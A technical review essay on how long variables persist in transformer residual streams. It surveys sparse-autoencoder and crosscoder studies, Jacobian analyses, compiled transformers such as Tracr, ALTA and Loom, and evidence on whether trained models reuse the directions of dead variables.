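Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, found longer lifetimes with a looser test in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Their method, SAE Match, compares the weights of two layers' dictionaries instead of their activations. After rescaling to account for the stream's growth, it pairs each feature with exactly one feature in the other layer to minimise the total squared difference. A language model then rated the similarity of the paired features' descriptions from 1 to 3. For features from layers 10, 12 and 20, the ratings declined gradually and stayed substantial for about five layers. Because every feature gets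 a partner, however poor the match, the method doesn't directly count how many features disappear.

They also tried skipping a layer and rebuilding the next layer's input from the matched features. From layer 10 onwards, this reduced the model's performance only a little, but using the previous layer's reconstruction unchanged worked about as well. The test therefore mainly shows that one layer changes the residual stream only slightly.

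Before layer 10, almost none of the pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dictionaries. The average number of active features per token varies between 59 and 141 in the first five layers, and between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24. When they chose dictionaries whose averages were more similar across layers, the matched features reconstructed the next layer's vectors significantly better.

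Comparing directions alone can give much lower figures. In 2026, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* tracked features this way in models of gene activity in single cells and found that only 2–3% matched a feature in the next layer. This figure may not carry over to language models. Balcells and colleagues had also tried comparing directions in GPT-2 small, but dropped the measure after unpromising early results.

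### Why separate dictionaries make lifetimes look short

Two dictionaries can split the same vector into different features. Balcells and colleagues found a feature in layer 2 that detects "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related one in layer 4 that is specific to court evidence. If both features are rare and the narrower one is active on half of the tokens that activate the broader one, their correlation is about 0.7, far below 0.95, even if the model hasn't changed the direction for "evidence".

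They checked whether the next layer's dictionary had simply missed the features that disappeared. If it had, the old directions should show up in the reconstruction error, the part of the next layer's vector that its dictionary fails to rebuild. They found no sign of the old directions there and concluded that the features no longer exist downstream, possibly because the features split or merged. But the check can't show that the written vector is gone, because two or three new features could together rebuild the old direction and leave nothing of it in the error.

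To help separate changes in the model from errors in the method, researchers could run a baseline in which they train two dictionaries on the same layer from different random starts and count the matching features. Both dictionaries describe the same vectors, so any failures to match would have to come from the method. Neither paper reports such a baseline.

Lifetimes can also look short because the model moves a value to a new direction. Suppose each layer turns the direction that carries a value by 20 degrees. Because layers can only add to the stream, each one must write a vector that cancels 6% of the value along the current direction and adds 34% of it along a perpendicular one. After five layers, the new direction is 100 degrees from the original, so a method that compares directions finds no match, but a probe trained at that layer can still read the value just as accurately.

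The short lifetime is correct by the presence criterion, because the model has removed the original vector, but the variable may still persist by the other two criteria. Comparing activations avoids this problem, since a feature can change direction and still be active on the same tokens. Rotation is therefore unlikely to explain the high turnover in GPT-2 small, but splitting could.

### One dictionary for several layers

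In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one dictionary on the vectors from every layer, mostly in Pythia models, so they didn't need to match features between layers. On a single prompt, most features were active at only one layer, though the researchers had expected a feature to stay active once it switched on.

The layer at which a feature was active differed from token to token. A feature might be active at layer 4 for one word and at layer 9 for another. The variance of a feature's active layers within a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the variance across all tokens. So a feature that is active at many layers across all tokens may last for only one layer each time it appears.

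If rotation were the main cause, translating every layer into a common set of coordinates should lengthen these lifetimes. Lawson and colleagues tried this with the tuned lens, which learns a linear map from each layer to the last. Activity on single prompts spread over only modestly more layers. This result counts against rotation as the main cause, although the maps are trained to predict the model's output and may not align variables that don't affect it directly.

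Another cause may be that the dictionary keeps only the 32 strongest features for each vector. As later writes dilute an old value, it can drop out of the top 32 even though no component has changed it. Lawson and colleagues suspect that changing representations, and perhaps the growing size of later writes, make persistent variables hard to identify.

A crosscoder handles rotation more directly. It gives each feature a single activation across several layers but a separate output direction at each layer, so the direction can change without the feature being counted as a new one. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in what they described as a preliminary note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, crosscoders can distinguish features that persist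 unchanged from those that later layers modify.

But their weights are a poor measure of persistence, as Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, showed with crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of four models. They scored each feature by

$$c = \frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell},$$

where $S_\ell$ measures the importance of layer $\ell$ to the feature. The score is 8 if all the layers matter equally and 1 if only one matters. When $S_\ell$ was the length of the feature's output direction at each layer, the average score was above 7. When it was the relative change in the feature's activation after they hid that layer from the crosscoder, the average was only about 2.

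Demou and colleagues then modified the crosscoder to share structure across layers and hid random layers during training. This roughly doubled the second score. A feature for US states and cities in Gemma 2 2B scored 6.9, while a digit detector scored 1.0 despite scoring 5.8 by length. But hiding layers favors features that draw on many layers, so the training partly causes the longer spans.

I'd expect neither score to equal a lifetime in the model.

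If a value stays unchanged for eight layers, the crosscoder needs to read it at only one of them. The second score would then be 1, its minimum, and would understate how long the value lasts. The first score can overstate it, because a feature can help rebuild a layer's vectors by standing in for other things that tend to occur with it.

### Deleting features in GPT-2 small

None of these scores shows whether the model uses a feature. A forum post, *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, tests this by deleting features one at a time at each layer and recording how the next layer's features change. On the prompt "Copyright (C", the strongest effects formed four chains, each with a consistent meaning: one for parentheses, two for words beginning with C, and one for acronyms. The post compares the residual stream to working memory.

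The architecture produces the links in such a chain almost automatically. Deleting a vector from the stream at layer 4 also removes it from layer 5's input, so any layer-5 feature with a similar direction weakens. A chain is therefore evidence that something persists, but only a change in the prediction shows that the model uses it.

The author tested this by deleting whole chains on new prompts and, as a control, deleting the same number of arbitrary features at the same layers.

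| Chain | Layers deleted | Top token's probability before | Fall after deleting the chain | Fall after deleting the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | 3–7 | 42.2% | 42.2 points | 3.0 points |
| C-words, first chain | 3–9 | 14.9% | 14.9 points | 14.8 points |
| C-words, second chain | 1–10 | 14.9% | 14.9 points | 14.9 points |
| Acronyms | 4–10 | 99.9% | 80.7 points | 1.5 points |

Deleting the parentheses and acronym chains clearly did more damage than deleting their controls. For the C-words, deleting arbitrary features damaged the top prediction just as much, so those results provide little evidence about the chains. The two successful tests cover only one prompt each, and because they deleted a chain from all its layers at once, they don't show how late the model still needed the value.

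Keeping only the features in the chains also ruined the output. Deleting them on random texts should have had no effect, but the effects seemed random. The author accepts that the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which these chains are self-contained circuits, must be false.

### How many directions affect the final vector?

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) measured without a dictionary how changes travel through the layers. They computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix describing how a tiny change in the stream before the layer alters the stream after it. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the effect of an early change on the final vector.

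This product stretches or shrinks changes along different perpendicular directions by factors $\sigma_i$, its singular values. Fernando and Guitchounts summarised them with an effective rank like the one Wang and colleagues computed for activations, but based on these factors:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank is about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. Training seems to cause most of this drop. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank across all layers is about 326 with random initial weights and about 42 after training. That is a fall by a factor of about eight, though the paper describes it as two orders of magnitude. The real fall may be larger, because the calculation kept at most 512 directions while multiplying the matrices.

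A low effective rank doesn't show that few input directions survive to the end of a model. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 do, and that this limits how many independent features can travel from the embedding to the output. But the formula for effective rank squares the factor by which the model stretches changes along each direction, so a few large factors dominate the result. Suppose a model stretches changes along seven directions by a factor of 100 and passes on changes along the other 4,089 unaltered. Its effective rank is about 12, although a value stored along any of the 4,096 directions reaches the end.

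A model can store a variable reliably and still have low sensitivity to small changes in it. For example, a neuron that fires only above ½ doesn't respond to a small change in a stored 0, which can help the model filter out interference. The product also starts from the first layer's input, so it doesn't count variables that later layers compute. Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token's vector through the layers without the other tokens, which leaves out any information that attention heads would bring in from those tokens.

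In the same Llama model, Wang and colleagues' figure for the stream's own vectors was about 90% of the width. The stream can therefore vary along thousands of directions, even though a few dominate its sensitivity. Neither figure measures the number of live variables.

The Jacobians are more informative about rotation. For each layer of Llama, Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 input directions with the strongest effects to the 64 output directions in which those effects appear. The overlap would be 1 if the two sets spanned the same space and about 0.016 if they were random. The measured overlap rises from about 0.04 at layer 2 to about 0.70 at layer 29, so the strongest signals change direction mostly in the early layers. This might contribute to SAE Match's failures in early layers, though SAE Match was tested on a different model and its uneven dictionaries are a simpler explanation.

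### Massive activations

Massive activations are extreme values in a few of the stream's coordinates at particular tokens, and they are so large that researchers can follow them without a dictionary. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, they first appear at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink, according to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). The last layers must therefore cancel most of what the early layer wrote.

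Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that in several language models a single coordinate of the input to one MLP layer controls whether a token develops massive activations. Once that coordinate is large enough, or in some models small enough, the layer writes the massive activation in one step. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the resulting vector keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers.

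The vector in Qwen3-4B lasts about 28 layers, which is very long, but it is nearly the same for different inputs. It can mark a token as special but stores little about the text. Like any constant vector, it takes up little room and would harm other variables at that token mainly through dilution.

### Token identity

The identity of a token can disappear much sooner. Language models split uncommon words into pieces that often have little to do with the word's meaning. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson et al., 2024) found that in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, the last token of such words, and of names such as "Neil Young", rapidly loses information about the current and previous tokens in the early layers.

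The embedding writes the current token's identity before the first layer, so we know exactly where this variable begins. Where it ends depends on context. Token identity fades markedly where a token completes a longer word or name, and Feucht and colleagues use this fading to detect which groups of tokens the model treats as single items. An average lifetime for token identity would hide this dependence on context.

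This loss of readability doesn't establish when the model stopped using the information. By the injectivity theorem, the hidden states could still determine the tokens in principle, even where the tokens are hard to read from them. Causal effect can also end very early, as McDougall and colleagues showed by deleting the token embedding in GPT-2 small. The original vector had no causal effect after the first MLP layer, but that layer's own version of the token preserved its identity.

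## How do compiled transformers allot the residual stream?

A program determines every weight in a compiled transformer, so researchers know where each variable begins and ends, which they have to infer in a trained model. The compiler Tracr gives each variable its own slot, a fixed set of dimensions that no other variable uses at any layer. Other constructed transformers overwrite slots, and some couldn't work without doing so.

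### From program to weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation works on each token separately, like an MLP. A "select" operation determines, for every pair of tokens, whether one should attend to the other, and an "aggregate" operation averages a variable over the selected tokens. Together, select and aggregate function as one attention head.

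Lindner and colleagues describe six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation. The graph starts at the tokens and their positions and ends at the output.
2. Work out which values each node can produce. There are finitely many, because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite.
3. Translate each node separately into an attention head or an MLP, using hand-designed templates.
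4. Assign these components to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Tracr uses rules of thumb for this, which give a correct order but sometimes more layers than necessary.
5. Build the residual stream as the direct sum of all the components' input and output spaces.
6. Convert everything into weight matrices, and set the model's depth and width to fit.

A direct sum puts spaces side by side without overlap, so a variable with five dimensions and another with three take up eight. The width of the stream is therefore the sum of the variables' dimensions. Each variable's dimensions stay reserved in every layer, including those before it is computed and those after its last use. Variables don't interfere with each other because their subspaces are perpendicular, and new variables don't dilute old ones because Tracr leaves out layer normalisation, so erasing a variable would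 serve no purpose.

Slots for one-hot codes can be larger than necessary, because Tracr sometimes lists values that never occur, and the dimensions for those values are zero on every input. Matching on two variables at once takes especially many dimensions. Tracr can't combine two selections with "and", so the programmer has to create a single variable whose values are pairs. If each original variable has ten values, the combined variable takes up 100 dimensions, and the attention head needs one such variable for its queries and another for its keys.

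### Counting "x"

The program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x" marks each "x", selects all positions up to and including the current one, and averages the marks over those positions. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve are for the input and hold one-hot codes for the token and its position, plus a constant 1 that components use as a bias. The other two hold the mark and the fraction.

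On the input "x a c x", after a marker for the beginning of the sequence, these two dimensions change as follows:

| After | Mark at each token | Fraction at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| First attention layer | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| First MLP | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second attention layer | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Second MLP | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

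The first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing. They are there only because Tracr alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention.

Nothing uses the mark after the second attention layer reads it, but it remains in the stream until the end. The unembedding reads only the fraction, so the other 13 of the 14 dimensions hold values that are no longer needed. The mark is also redundant, because the one-hot code for the token already has an entry for "x" with the same value.

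A more efficient compiler could have the attention layer average that entry directly. The first MLP could clear the entry for "a", and the attention layer could then write the fraction there. That would reduce the width to 12. Lindner and colleagues list permanently reserved space among Tracr's inefficiencies, and also tried compressing the finished models by training.

A compact encoding can save more dimensions than reusing a slot. On sequences of up to four tokens, the fraction has seven possible values, so a one-hot code would take seven dimensions, while a numerical encoding takes one. But Tracr's heads can't use numerical variables as queries or keys, which have to be categorical.

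### Separate slots in trained models

The models in *Learning Transformer Programs* store variables in separate slots, as Tracr's do, but their programs are learned through training. Each categorical attention head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values, and writes its result to a dedicated address. The layer appends this result to the end of the residual-stream vector, which is equivalent to adding it to dimensions that were zero until then. Training determines which variables a head reads and which values it matches, and the trained model can be converted into an equivalent Python program.

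If the model has $L$ layers with $H$ such heads each, and every variable has $k$ possible values, the final width is

$$(2 + LH)\,k.$$

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads and a width of 768. A Transformer Program of the same shape with ten-valued variables would need 1,460 dimensions, even without any MLP outputs. Each of the 144 heads would take ten dimensions, as would the token and its position.

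The paper reports performance on par with standard transformers of comparable size on its tasks, which include labelling names in text and sorting. So training can find useful programs without reusing directions, at least at this scale. The result can't show whether training would reuse directions if the architecture allowed it. The architecture forbids reuse to make the models readable, since information is hard to follow through a subspace that several heads write to.

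### Fixed slots with changing values

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language and compiler in which variables also have fixed slots, but their values can change. ALTA encodes categories and numbers as Tracr does, and represents a set with a 1 for each member. The compiled transformer applies the same attention and MLP weights repeatedly, which lets programs contain loops.

One example program computes whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Each token has a parity, which starts as the token itself, and a flag that shows whether the parity is final. In every round, attention copies the left neighbour's parity and flag into two more slots. If the neighbour's parity is final and the current token's isn't, the MLP combines the two parities and sets the current token's flag.

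On the input 1, 0, 1, the last token's attention copies the middle token's parity of 0 in the first round, so the last token's slot for its neighbour's parity holds $(1, 0)$. The middle token's parity isn't final yet, so the last token's own parity doesn't change. By the second round, the middle token has a final parity of 1, and attention adds $(0, 1)$ to the slot. If the old copy were still there, the slot would hold $(1, 1)$, which represents both 0 and 1.

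To prevent this, the MLP empties the slots for the copies at the end of every round. It also overwrites the token's own parity. In the second round, it changes the last token's parity from 1 to 0 by adding $(1, -1)$ to $(0, 1)$. The MLP has one hidden neuron for each of the program's seven rules, and four of these rules only empty the slots for the copies.

The saving grows with the number of rounds. An input of 40 tokens needs 39 rounds, each of which produces four two-dimensional results. Storing every result separately would take 312 dimensions, whereas ALTA uses eight, not counting the codes for positions. Shaw and colleagues' program for SCAN, a set of tasks that translate commands into sequences of actions, needs up to 512 layers, so separate slots would be even less practical.

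In ALTA, each slot always holds the same named variable. But it holds a new intermediate value of that variable in each round, so the model reuses directions in sequence.

### Memory operations with normalisation

A layer that repeats with the same weights writes to the same dimensions every time, so it can't simply give each round a new slot. Merrill and Sabharwal's repeating layers must also handle normalisation, which ALTA leaves out. A series of lemmas shows how these layers can write, read and delete values by normalising only selected coordinates.

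Normalising a single number on its own leaves only its sign. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore represent a number $z$ with four coordinates, in one of two forms:

$$\psi(z) = (z,\, 1,\, -z,\, -1), \qquad \phi(z) = \frac{\psi(z)}{\sqrt{z^2+1}}.$$

For $z = 3$, these are $(3, 1, -3, -1)$ and about $(0.95, 0.32, -0.95, -0.32)$. The ratio of the first two entries is 3 in both, so normalisation preserves the value. The vector $\phi(z)$ has the same length for every $z$.

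The read lemma says that a layer that selects these four coordinates receives $\phi(z)$, whichever form the stream holds.

Writing $\phi(z)$ to the residual stream takes two layers. The first layer computes $z$ with an attention head and adds $\psi(z)$ to empty coordinates. The second recomputes $z$ from the rest of the stream and adds $-\psi(z) + \phi(z)$ to the same coordinates, leaving only $\phi(z)$.

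The conversion makes deletion simple. A later layer reads $\phi(z)$ and adds $-\phi(z)$, which leaves zero. If the stream still held $\psi(3)$, the same operation would subtract 0.95 from 3 in the first coordinate and leave 2.05. Repeating the original computation with its signs flipped can delete vectors of any length, but only if the original output went into empty coordinates. Otherwise, the first computation would have changed the inputs that the second one needs.

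Deletion can require an extra layer, but it can often be done in a layer that is also doing other work. To test whether $x$ and $y$ are equal, for example, one layer writes $x - y$ to a temporary cell and computes the answer from it. The next layer adds $y - x$ to the cell to clear it, while its other components continue with the program. The construction for dividing small integers, however, needs an extra layer for clean-up, the last of its seven.

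Reusing coordinates keeps the width from growing with the number of rounds. In the construction for regular languages, a block of eight layers repeats about $\log_2 n$ times for a string of $n$ symbols. A string of 1,000 symbols goes through the block ten times, using the same coordinates each time.

### A computer in 155 dimensions

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) applies the same principle to a small computer with 22 kinds of instruction. Each pass through the transformer's eight layers executes one instruction, and the passes repeat until the program ends. The program is part of the input, so the weights are the same for every program.

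The default version has a width of 155 and 1,024 columns, which correspond to token positions. Of these columns, 32 are for temporary work, 64 each hold an 8-bit number, and 928 hold instructions. The 155 dimensions are therefore the room in one column, while most of the computer's memory is spread across columns. Turkcan divides them as follows:

| Contents | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Three addresses that make up an instruction | 30 |
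| One number in memory | 8 |
| Two operand registers and three decoded addresses | 46 |
| Address of the next instruction | 10 |
| The column's own address | 10 |
| Temporary buffers | 42 |
| Tag used when searching memory | 8 |
| Marker for the temporary columns | 1 |

The 22 instructions need little space because they share one subtraction step. Adding 1 to a number becomes subtracting −1, and copying a number becomes subtracting 0 from it. Layer 2 prepares the two operands, and layer 4 subtracts one from the other.

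Layer 4 writes the result of the subtraction into the register that held the number being subtracted from, so Loom reuses directions even within a single pass. Of the 80 neurons that layer 4 needs for this, 48 compute the result and 32 clear the operand registers.

Loom also replaces an address partway through its STORE instruction, which writes a number to a location the program has computed. Layer 2 subtracts the old address bit by bit and writes the computed one in its place. Layer 5 then uses the new address to find where the number should go.

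In Loom, Turkcan gives the LOAD and FIND instructions separate temporary buffers of ten and eight dimensions. LOAD fetches a number from a computed address, while FIND searches memory for a given number. No instruction does both, but the attention heads for both run on every pass and would interfere with each other in a shared buffer. A compiler that reuses slots therefore has to consider every component that reads a slot, including those whose results the program doesn't currently need.

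Small errors would also build up if each pass started from the last one's slightly wrong values. Loom represents each bit as −1 or 1, and if a bit of the stored numbers or the next instruction's address is within 0.1 of either value, the final layer resets it to that value. Turkcan reports that the model passed all 111 tests, some with programs that ran for up to 1,000 instructions. But Loom avoids the main difficulty of erasing in an ordinary language model, because the equations for its layers contain no normalisation.

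A looped transformer that predates Loom also overwrites its memory. Its one basic instruction, described in dimitrisp's *Can You Train a Computer?*, subtracts one number in memory from another and replaces the second number with the result.

A transformer can also keep its state in a growing sequence of tokens. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) presents a transformer that executes C code for millions of steps. According to Turkcan, it has seven layers and a width of only 36, and it records the execution as a growing trace. Each new token has its own residual stream, so the model shouldn't need to erase an old state to make room for the next.

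### Assigning slots by lifetime

Turkcan designed Loom's layout by hand, but a compiler could look for similar savings automatically, as ordinary compilers do when they fit many program variables into a processor's few registers. The daily.dev summary of *I Built a Tiny Computer Inside a Transformer* compares the reuse of slots in a compiled transformer to this process, but it is secondhand and therefore weak evidence of how that compiler works.

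The standard approach is liveness analysis, which finds the layers between the writing of each variable and its last use. Suppose a program has five variables of eight dimensions each. A is needed over layers 0–2, B over 1–3, C over 3–5, D over 4–6 and E over 5–6. Tracr's method would give them 40 dimensions. But no more than three are ever live at once, so three slots with a total of 24 dimensions are enough:

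| Layer | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Live variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | empty | empty | 1 |
| 1 | A | B | empty | 2 |
| 2 | A | B | empty | 2 |
| 3 | clear A | B | C | 2 |
| 4 | D | clear B | C | 2 |
| 5 | D | E | C | 3 |
| 6 | D | E | C (dead) | 2 |

Reusing slots requires two clearing operations, because D moves into A's slot and E into B's, and those slots must be empty first. C can stay in place at the end because no other variable needs its slot. With one-hot codes, each clearing takes eight ReLU neurons, or 16 if the values can be negative.

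Not clearing the slot would save those neurons, but D's readers would then get the sum of A and D. A reader could recover D by subtracting A, but that would require keeping A in another slot, where it would take up as much room as before.

To store variables exactly in separate slots, the residual stream must be at least as wide as the total size of the live variables at the layer where that total is largest. A compiler that knows the lifetimes in advance can always reach this minimum, even when the variables have different sizes, because a component's weights can read a variable from any set of dimensions. Free space therefore can't be split into pieces too small to use, as it can in an ordinary computer's memory.

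The order of operations also affects the width needed. If the last component that uses C could run in layer 4 instead of layer 5, no more than two variables would be live at once, and 16 dimensions would be enough. The compiler would then need three clearing operations. No slot would be idle between variables, so the layer that removes an old value would also have to write the new one. In Tracr, moving an operation to another layer doesn't change the width, because every variable keeps its slot throughout.

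Models compiled with Tracr do not reuse directions, but some other compiled transformers do. Tracr sets the width to fit the program, so there is always room for separate slots. An ordinary language model's width is fixed before training, so everything it learns has to fit within that width.

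## Do trained transformers reuse the directions of variables they no longer need?

Nobody appears to have shown that a trained transformer clears a variable it no longer needs and then stores a new one in the same directions. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the architecture allows this by designing layers by hand that overwrite stored values in this way. But the closest experiments on trained models either left plenty of room in the residual stream or gave the model no way to clear it. Some small sorting models also provide indirect evidence against reuse.

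### What would count as reuse

Suppose a model writes variable A, uses it, and later writes variable B. To show sequential reuse, an experiment has to establish three things:

1. Some component removes A after its last use.
2. B's subspace overlaps A's by more than chance.
3. Blocking the removal of A makes later components read B less accurately.

A model reuses the directions of a variable A if it removes A and stores a later variable B in directions that overlap with A's. If nothing removes A, the overlap is just superposition. If A and B don't overlap, the removal must have some other effect, such as correcting a prediction. The six erasing heads in GELU-4L meet only the removal condition, and only if the vector they remove was a variable.

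To measure overlap, let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the matrices that project onto the two subspaces, and let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be their dimensions. The share of B's subspace that lies in A's is

$$\frac{\text{tr}(P_A P_B)}{r_B},$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The share is 1 if A's subspace contains all of B's and 0 if the two are perpendicular. For random subspaces in a stream of width $d$, it averages $r_A/d$, because a random vector spreads its squared length evenly over all $d$ dimensions on average. For a 10-dimensional A, chance is about 2% at a width of 512 and 16% at a width of 64.

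Overlap above this level doesn't by itself show reuse. Trained models use some directions more than others, which raises the overlap between all pairs of variables, so a better baseline is the overlap between variables that are live at the same time. Variables may also overlap simply because their meanings are related.

The third condition also needs a control, because leaving A in place dilutes B even if the two are perpendicular. Researchers should compare the damage from leaving A in place with the damage from adding a vector of the same length along directions that the components that read B don't use.

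### Squeezing a compiled model

The nearest controlled test starts from compiled models, whose variables are all known. Lindner and colleagues squeezed the residual streams of two Tracr models into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix $W$, which has a row of length $d$ for each of the $D$ original dimensions. Every component in every layer writes to the narrow stream through $W$ and reads from it through the transpose of $W$. If $x_j$ is the value in original dimension $j$ and $w_j$ is the matching row, a component that reads dimension $i$ gets

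$$\sum_j x_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j).$$

The reading is exact if $w_i$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the rows of all other non-zero values. Training minimised the sum of two losses, one for differences between the final outputs of the original and compressed models, and one for squared differences between their outputs at each layer.

For the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, the stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. At a width of 8, the entry for the token "x", the mark for "x" and the fraction mostly had separate directions. The compression dropped the entries for "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need. The position codes overlapped, which does little harm because each token has only one position. The mark for "x" and the entry for the token "x" partly overlapped, since they hold nearly the same information.

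The mark and the fraction are the natural candidates for reuse here, because no component uses the mark once the second attention layer has written the fraction. Their directions stayed mostly separate, but the set-up made this almost inevitable, because all layers share the same $W$ and no compiled component subtracts the mark. If the two had the same direction, the last token of "x a c x" would give 1½ instead of ½. The loss on layer outputs also penalizes erasure, because an erasing component would add an output that the original layer doesn't have. So the experiment can show superposition but not sequential reuse.

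Giving each layer its own projection, an option Lindner and colleagues mention, wouldn't be enough, because a later projection could ignore the old mark but couldn't remove it. A fair test would also require training the layers themselves, and the researchers would then no longer know for certain which program the model runs.

They had this problem even with frozen layers. Their second program sorts numbers by working out each number's place in the sorted order and then moving it there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original model's averaged only about 0.8. The original stores the target place as a one-hot code, while the compressed model appears to store it as a number along one dimension. A model short of room can therefore save dimensions by changing an encoding, without clearing anything.

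Lindner and colleagues also write that real models "likely reuse dimensions for multiple features". They present no measurement of this, and the phrase could equally describe superposition.

### Separate subspaces in models with room to spare

In the variable-binding task of Wu and colleagues, the model has to follow a chain of one to four assignments until it reaches a number, while ignoring distractor chains. For the first 800 steps of training, the model guessed among the numbers and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to favour numbers from the first two lines, which raised accuracy to 56%. It did not learn to follow the chains until much later.

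Wu and colleagues traced the final model's computation by changing the number at the start of the chain and copying activations from the changed run into the original run, one layer and token at a time. In most programs, the number moves along the right-hand sides of the assignments, mainly in layers 6 to 9, before attention heads in layer 11 move it to the end of the query. One head handles both the second and third steps of the chain, which suggests that the number has a similar representation at different tokens.

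Using the same directions at different tokens isn't sequential reuse, because each token has its own residual stream. Wu and colleagues also located the subspaces for numbers and names at only one depth, the input to layer 6. These subspaces take up at most 36 of the 512 dimensions, so reuse wasn't necessary.

Two places in this model are still worth checking. In a line such as "q = b", the right-hand token starts as the letter "b" and later receives b's value. The model may no longer need the letter there, so it could write the number into the letter's directions. The final model also still tends to favour line 1, but overrides this tendency when the answer is elsewhere. If the number from line 1 still reaches the end of the query in those cases, a later layer must either cancel or outweigh it. The copying experiments don't show which happens.

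Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that the language model Qwen3-32B represents the traits of the current and previous characters in separate subspaces. They gave it descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and recorded the residual stream at the full stops in layer 45 of 64. They then trained four classifiers together with a rule for choosing between them at each token. One classifier specialised in the current character's trait and another in the previous character's. These two classifiers' weights had a correlation of only 0.11.

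A single token's stream therefore holds two values of the same kind at once, in nearly separate directions, so neither has replaced the other. The traits of two characters need at most 30 of the stream's several thousand dimensions. The small correlation is still well above chance, since two random directions in such a wide stream typically have a correlation below 0.02. It is also measured between the directions along which a classifier can read the traits, which in superposition can differ from the directions in which the model wrote them.

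Researchers can also vary how many variables a model has to track. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained small transformers to predict sequences produced by several interacting agents. To predict well, a model has to track the probabilities of each agent's hidden states. In one experiment each agent had nine possible states, so its probabilities took up eight dimensions. Tracking every combination of states for five agents would take $9^5 - 1 = 59{,}048$ dimensions, while tracking each agent separately would take only 40. The trained models tracked each agent separately.

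With three, four or five agents, the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the residual stream's variation was within one of the number the compact form requires. But the model needs the probabilities for all the agents at the same time, so the experiment couldn't show whether new variables reuse the directions of ones it no longer needs.

### Dead values in narrow sorting models

The models in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* are narrower relative to their task, with a width of 64 and vocabularies of 128 to 1,024 numbers. Deleting the first attention layer's output after the first MLP had read it barely changed their predictions.

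Suppose a later component wrote a new variable into the old output's directions, and the model relied on reading it there. Deleting the old output would then change the reading, even if the model had already erased it, because a second deletion would leave its negative in the stream. We should therefore expect some predictions to change, and almost none did. However, predictions are a coarse measure, because the model picks the number with the highest score and a small error may not change which number that is.

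These models seem to handle old values by not reading them. In 13 of the 15 models that clearly depended on both attention layers, replacing the second attention layer's entire input with the first MLP's output lowered accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. The second attention layer evidently reads along directions in which the embedding and the first attention layer's output have very small components.

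The first MLP's output also no longer seems to be needed by the end in 12 of the 17 two-stage models, where removing it just before the final readout left at least 91% of predictions unchanged. In the other five, the same removal left only 2% to 47% unchanged, so a value's lifetime can differ between models that learn the same task. Four of these five had the largest vocabulary, but that is too few models to show that crowding was the cause.

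### An experiment that varies the width

Nobody appears to have trained models of several widths on one task and measured how much the directions of new variables overlap with those of variables the model no longer needs. The experiment would require a task whose intermediate values are known in advance and stop being needed at known points.

One option is a chain of six single-digit results. The first two would depend only on digits from the prompt, and each later result would depend on the previous two results and a new prompt digit. The last prompt token would specify the rule for combining these inputs, so that the model couldn't compute results early and leave them in other tokens' streams. A result is dead once the next two exist, so at most two finished results are live at a time.

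Researchers could train models with widths from 512 down to 32, using the same number of layers, heads and neurons at each width so that narrower models lose room but not components. With one-hot codes, separate slots for the six results take 60 dimensions. At a width of 32, some of the subspaces must therefore overlap. For $n$ subspaces of $r$ dimensions each, the average overlap over all pairs is at least

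$$\frac{nr/d - 1}{n - 1},$$

which is 0.175 here. This is below the chance level of 0.31, so a well-trained model could do better than random directions.

Reuse and superposition differ in which pairs of directions should overlap. Of the 15 pairs of results, only the five pairs of neighbours in the chain are live at the same time. If a model reuses directions, overlap should concentrate in the other ten pairs as the width falls, while neighbours stay nearly perpendicular. If nothing erases the dead results, they interfere just as live ones do, so the model gains much less from concentrating overlap in those ten pairs. It might still gain a little, because later writes dilute the oldest results. A difference in overlap would therefore be suggestive but not conclusive.

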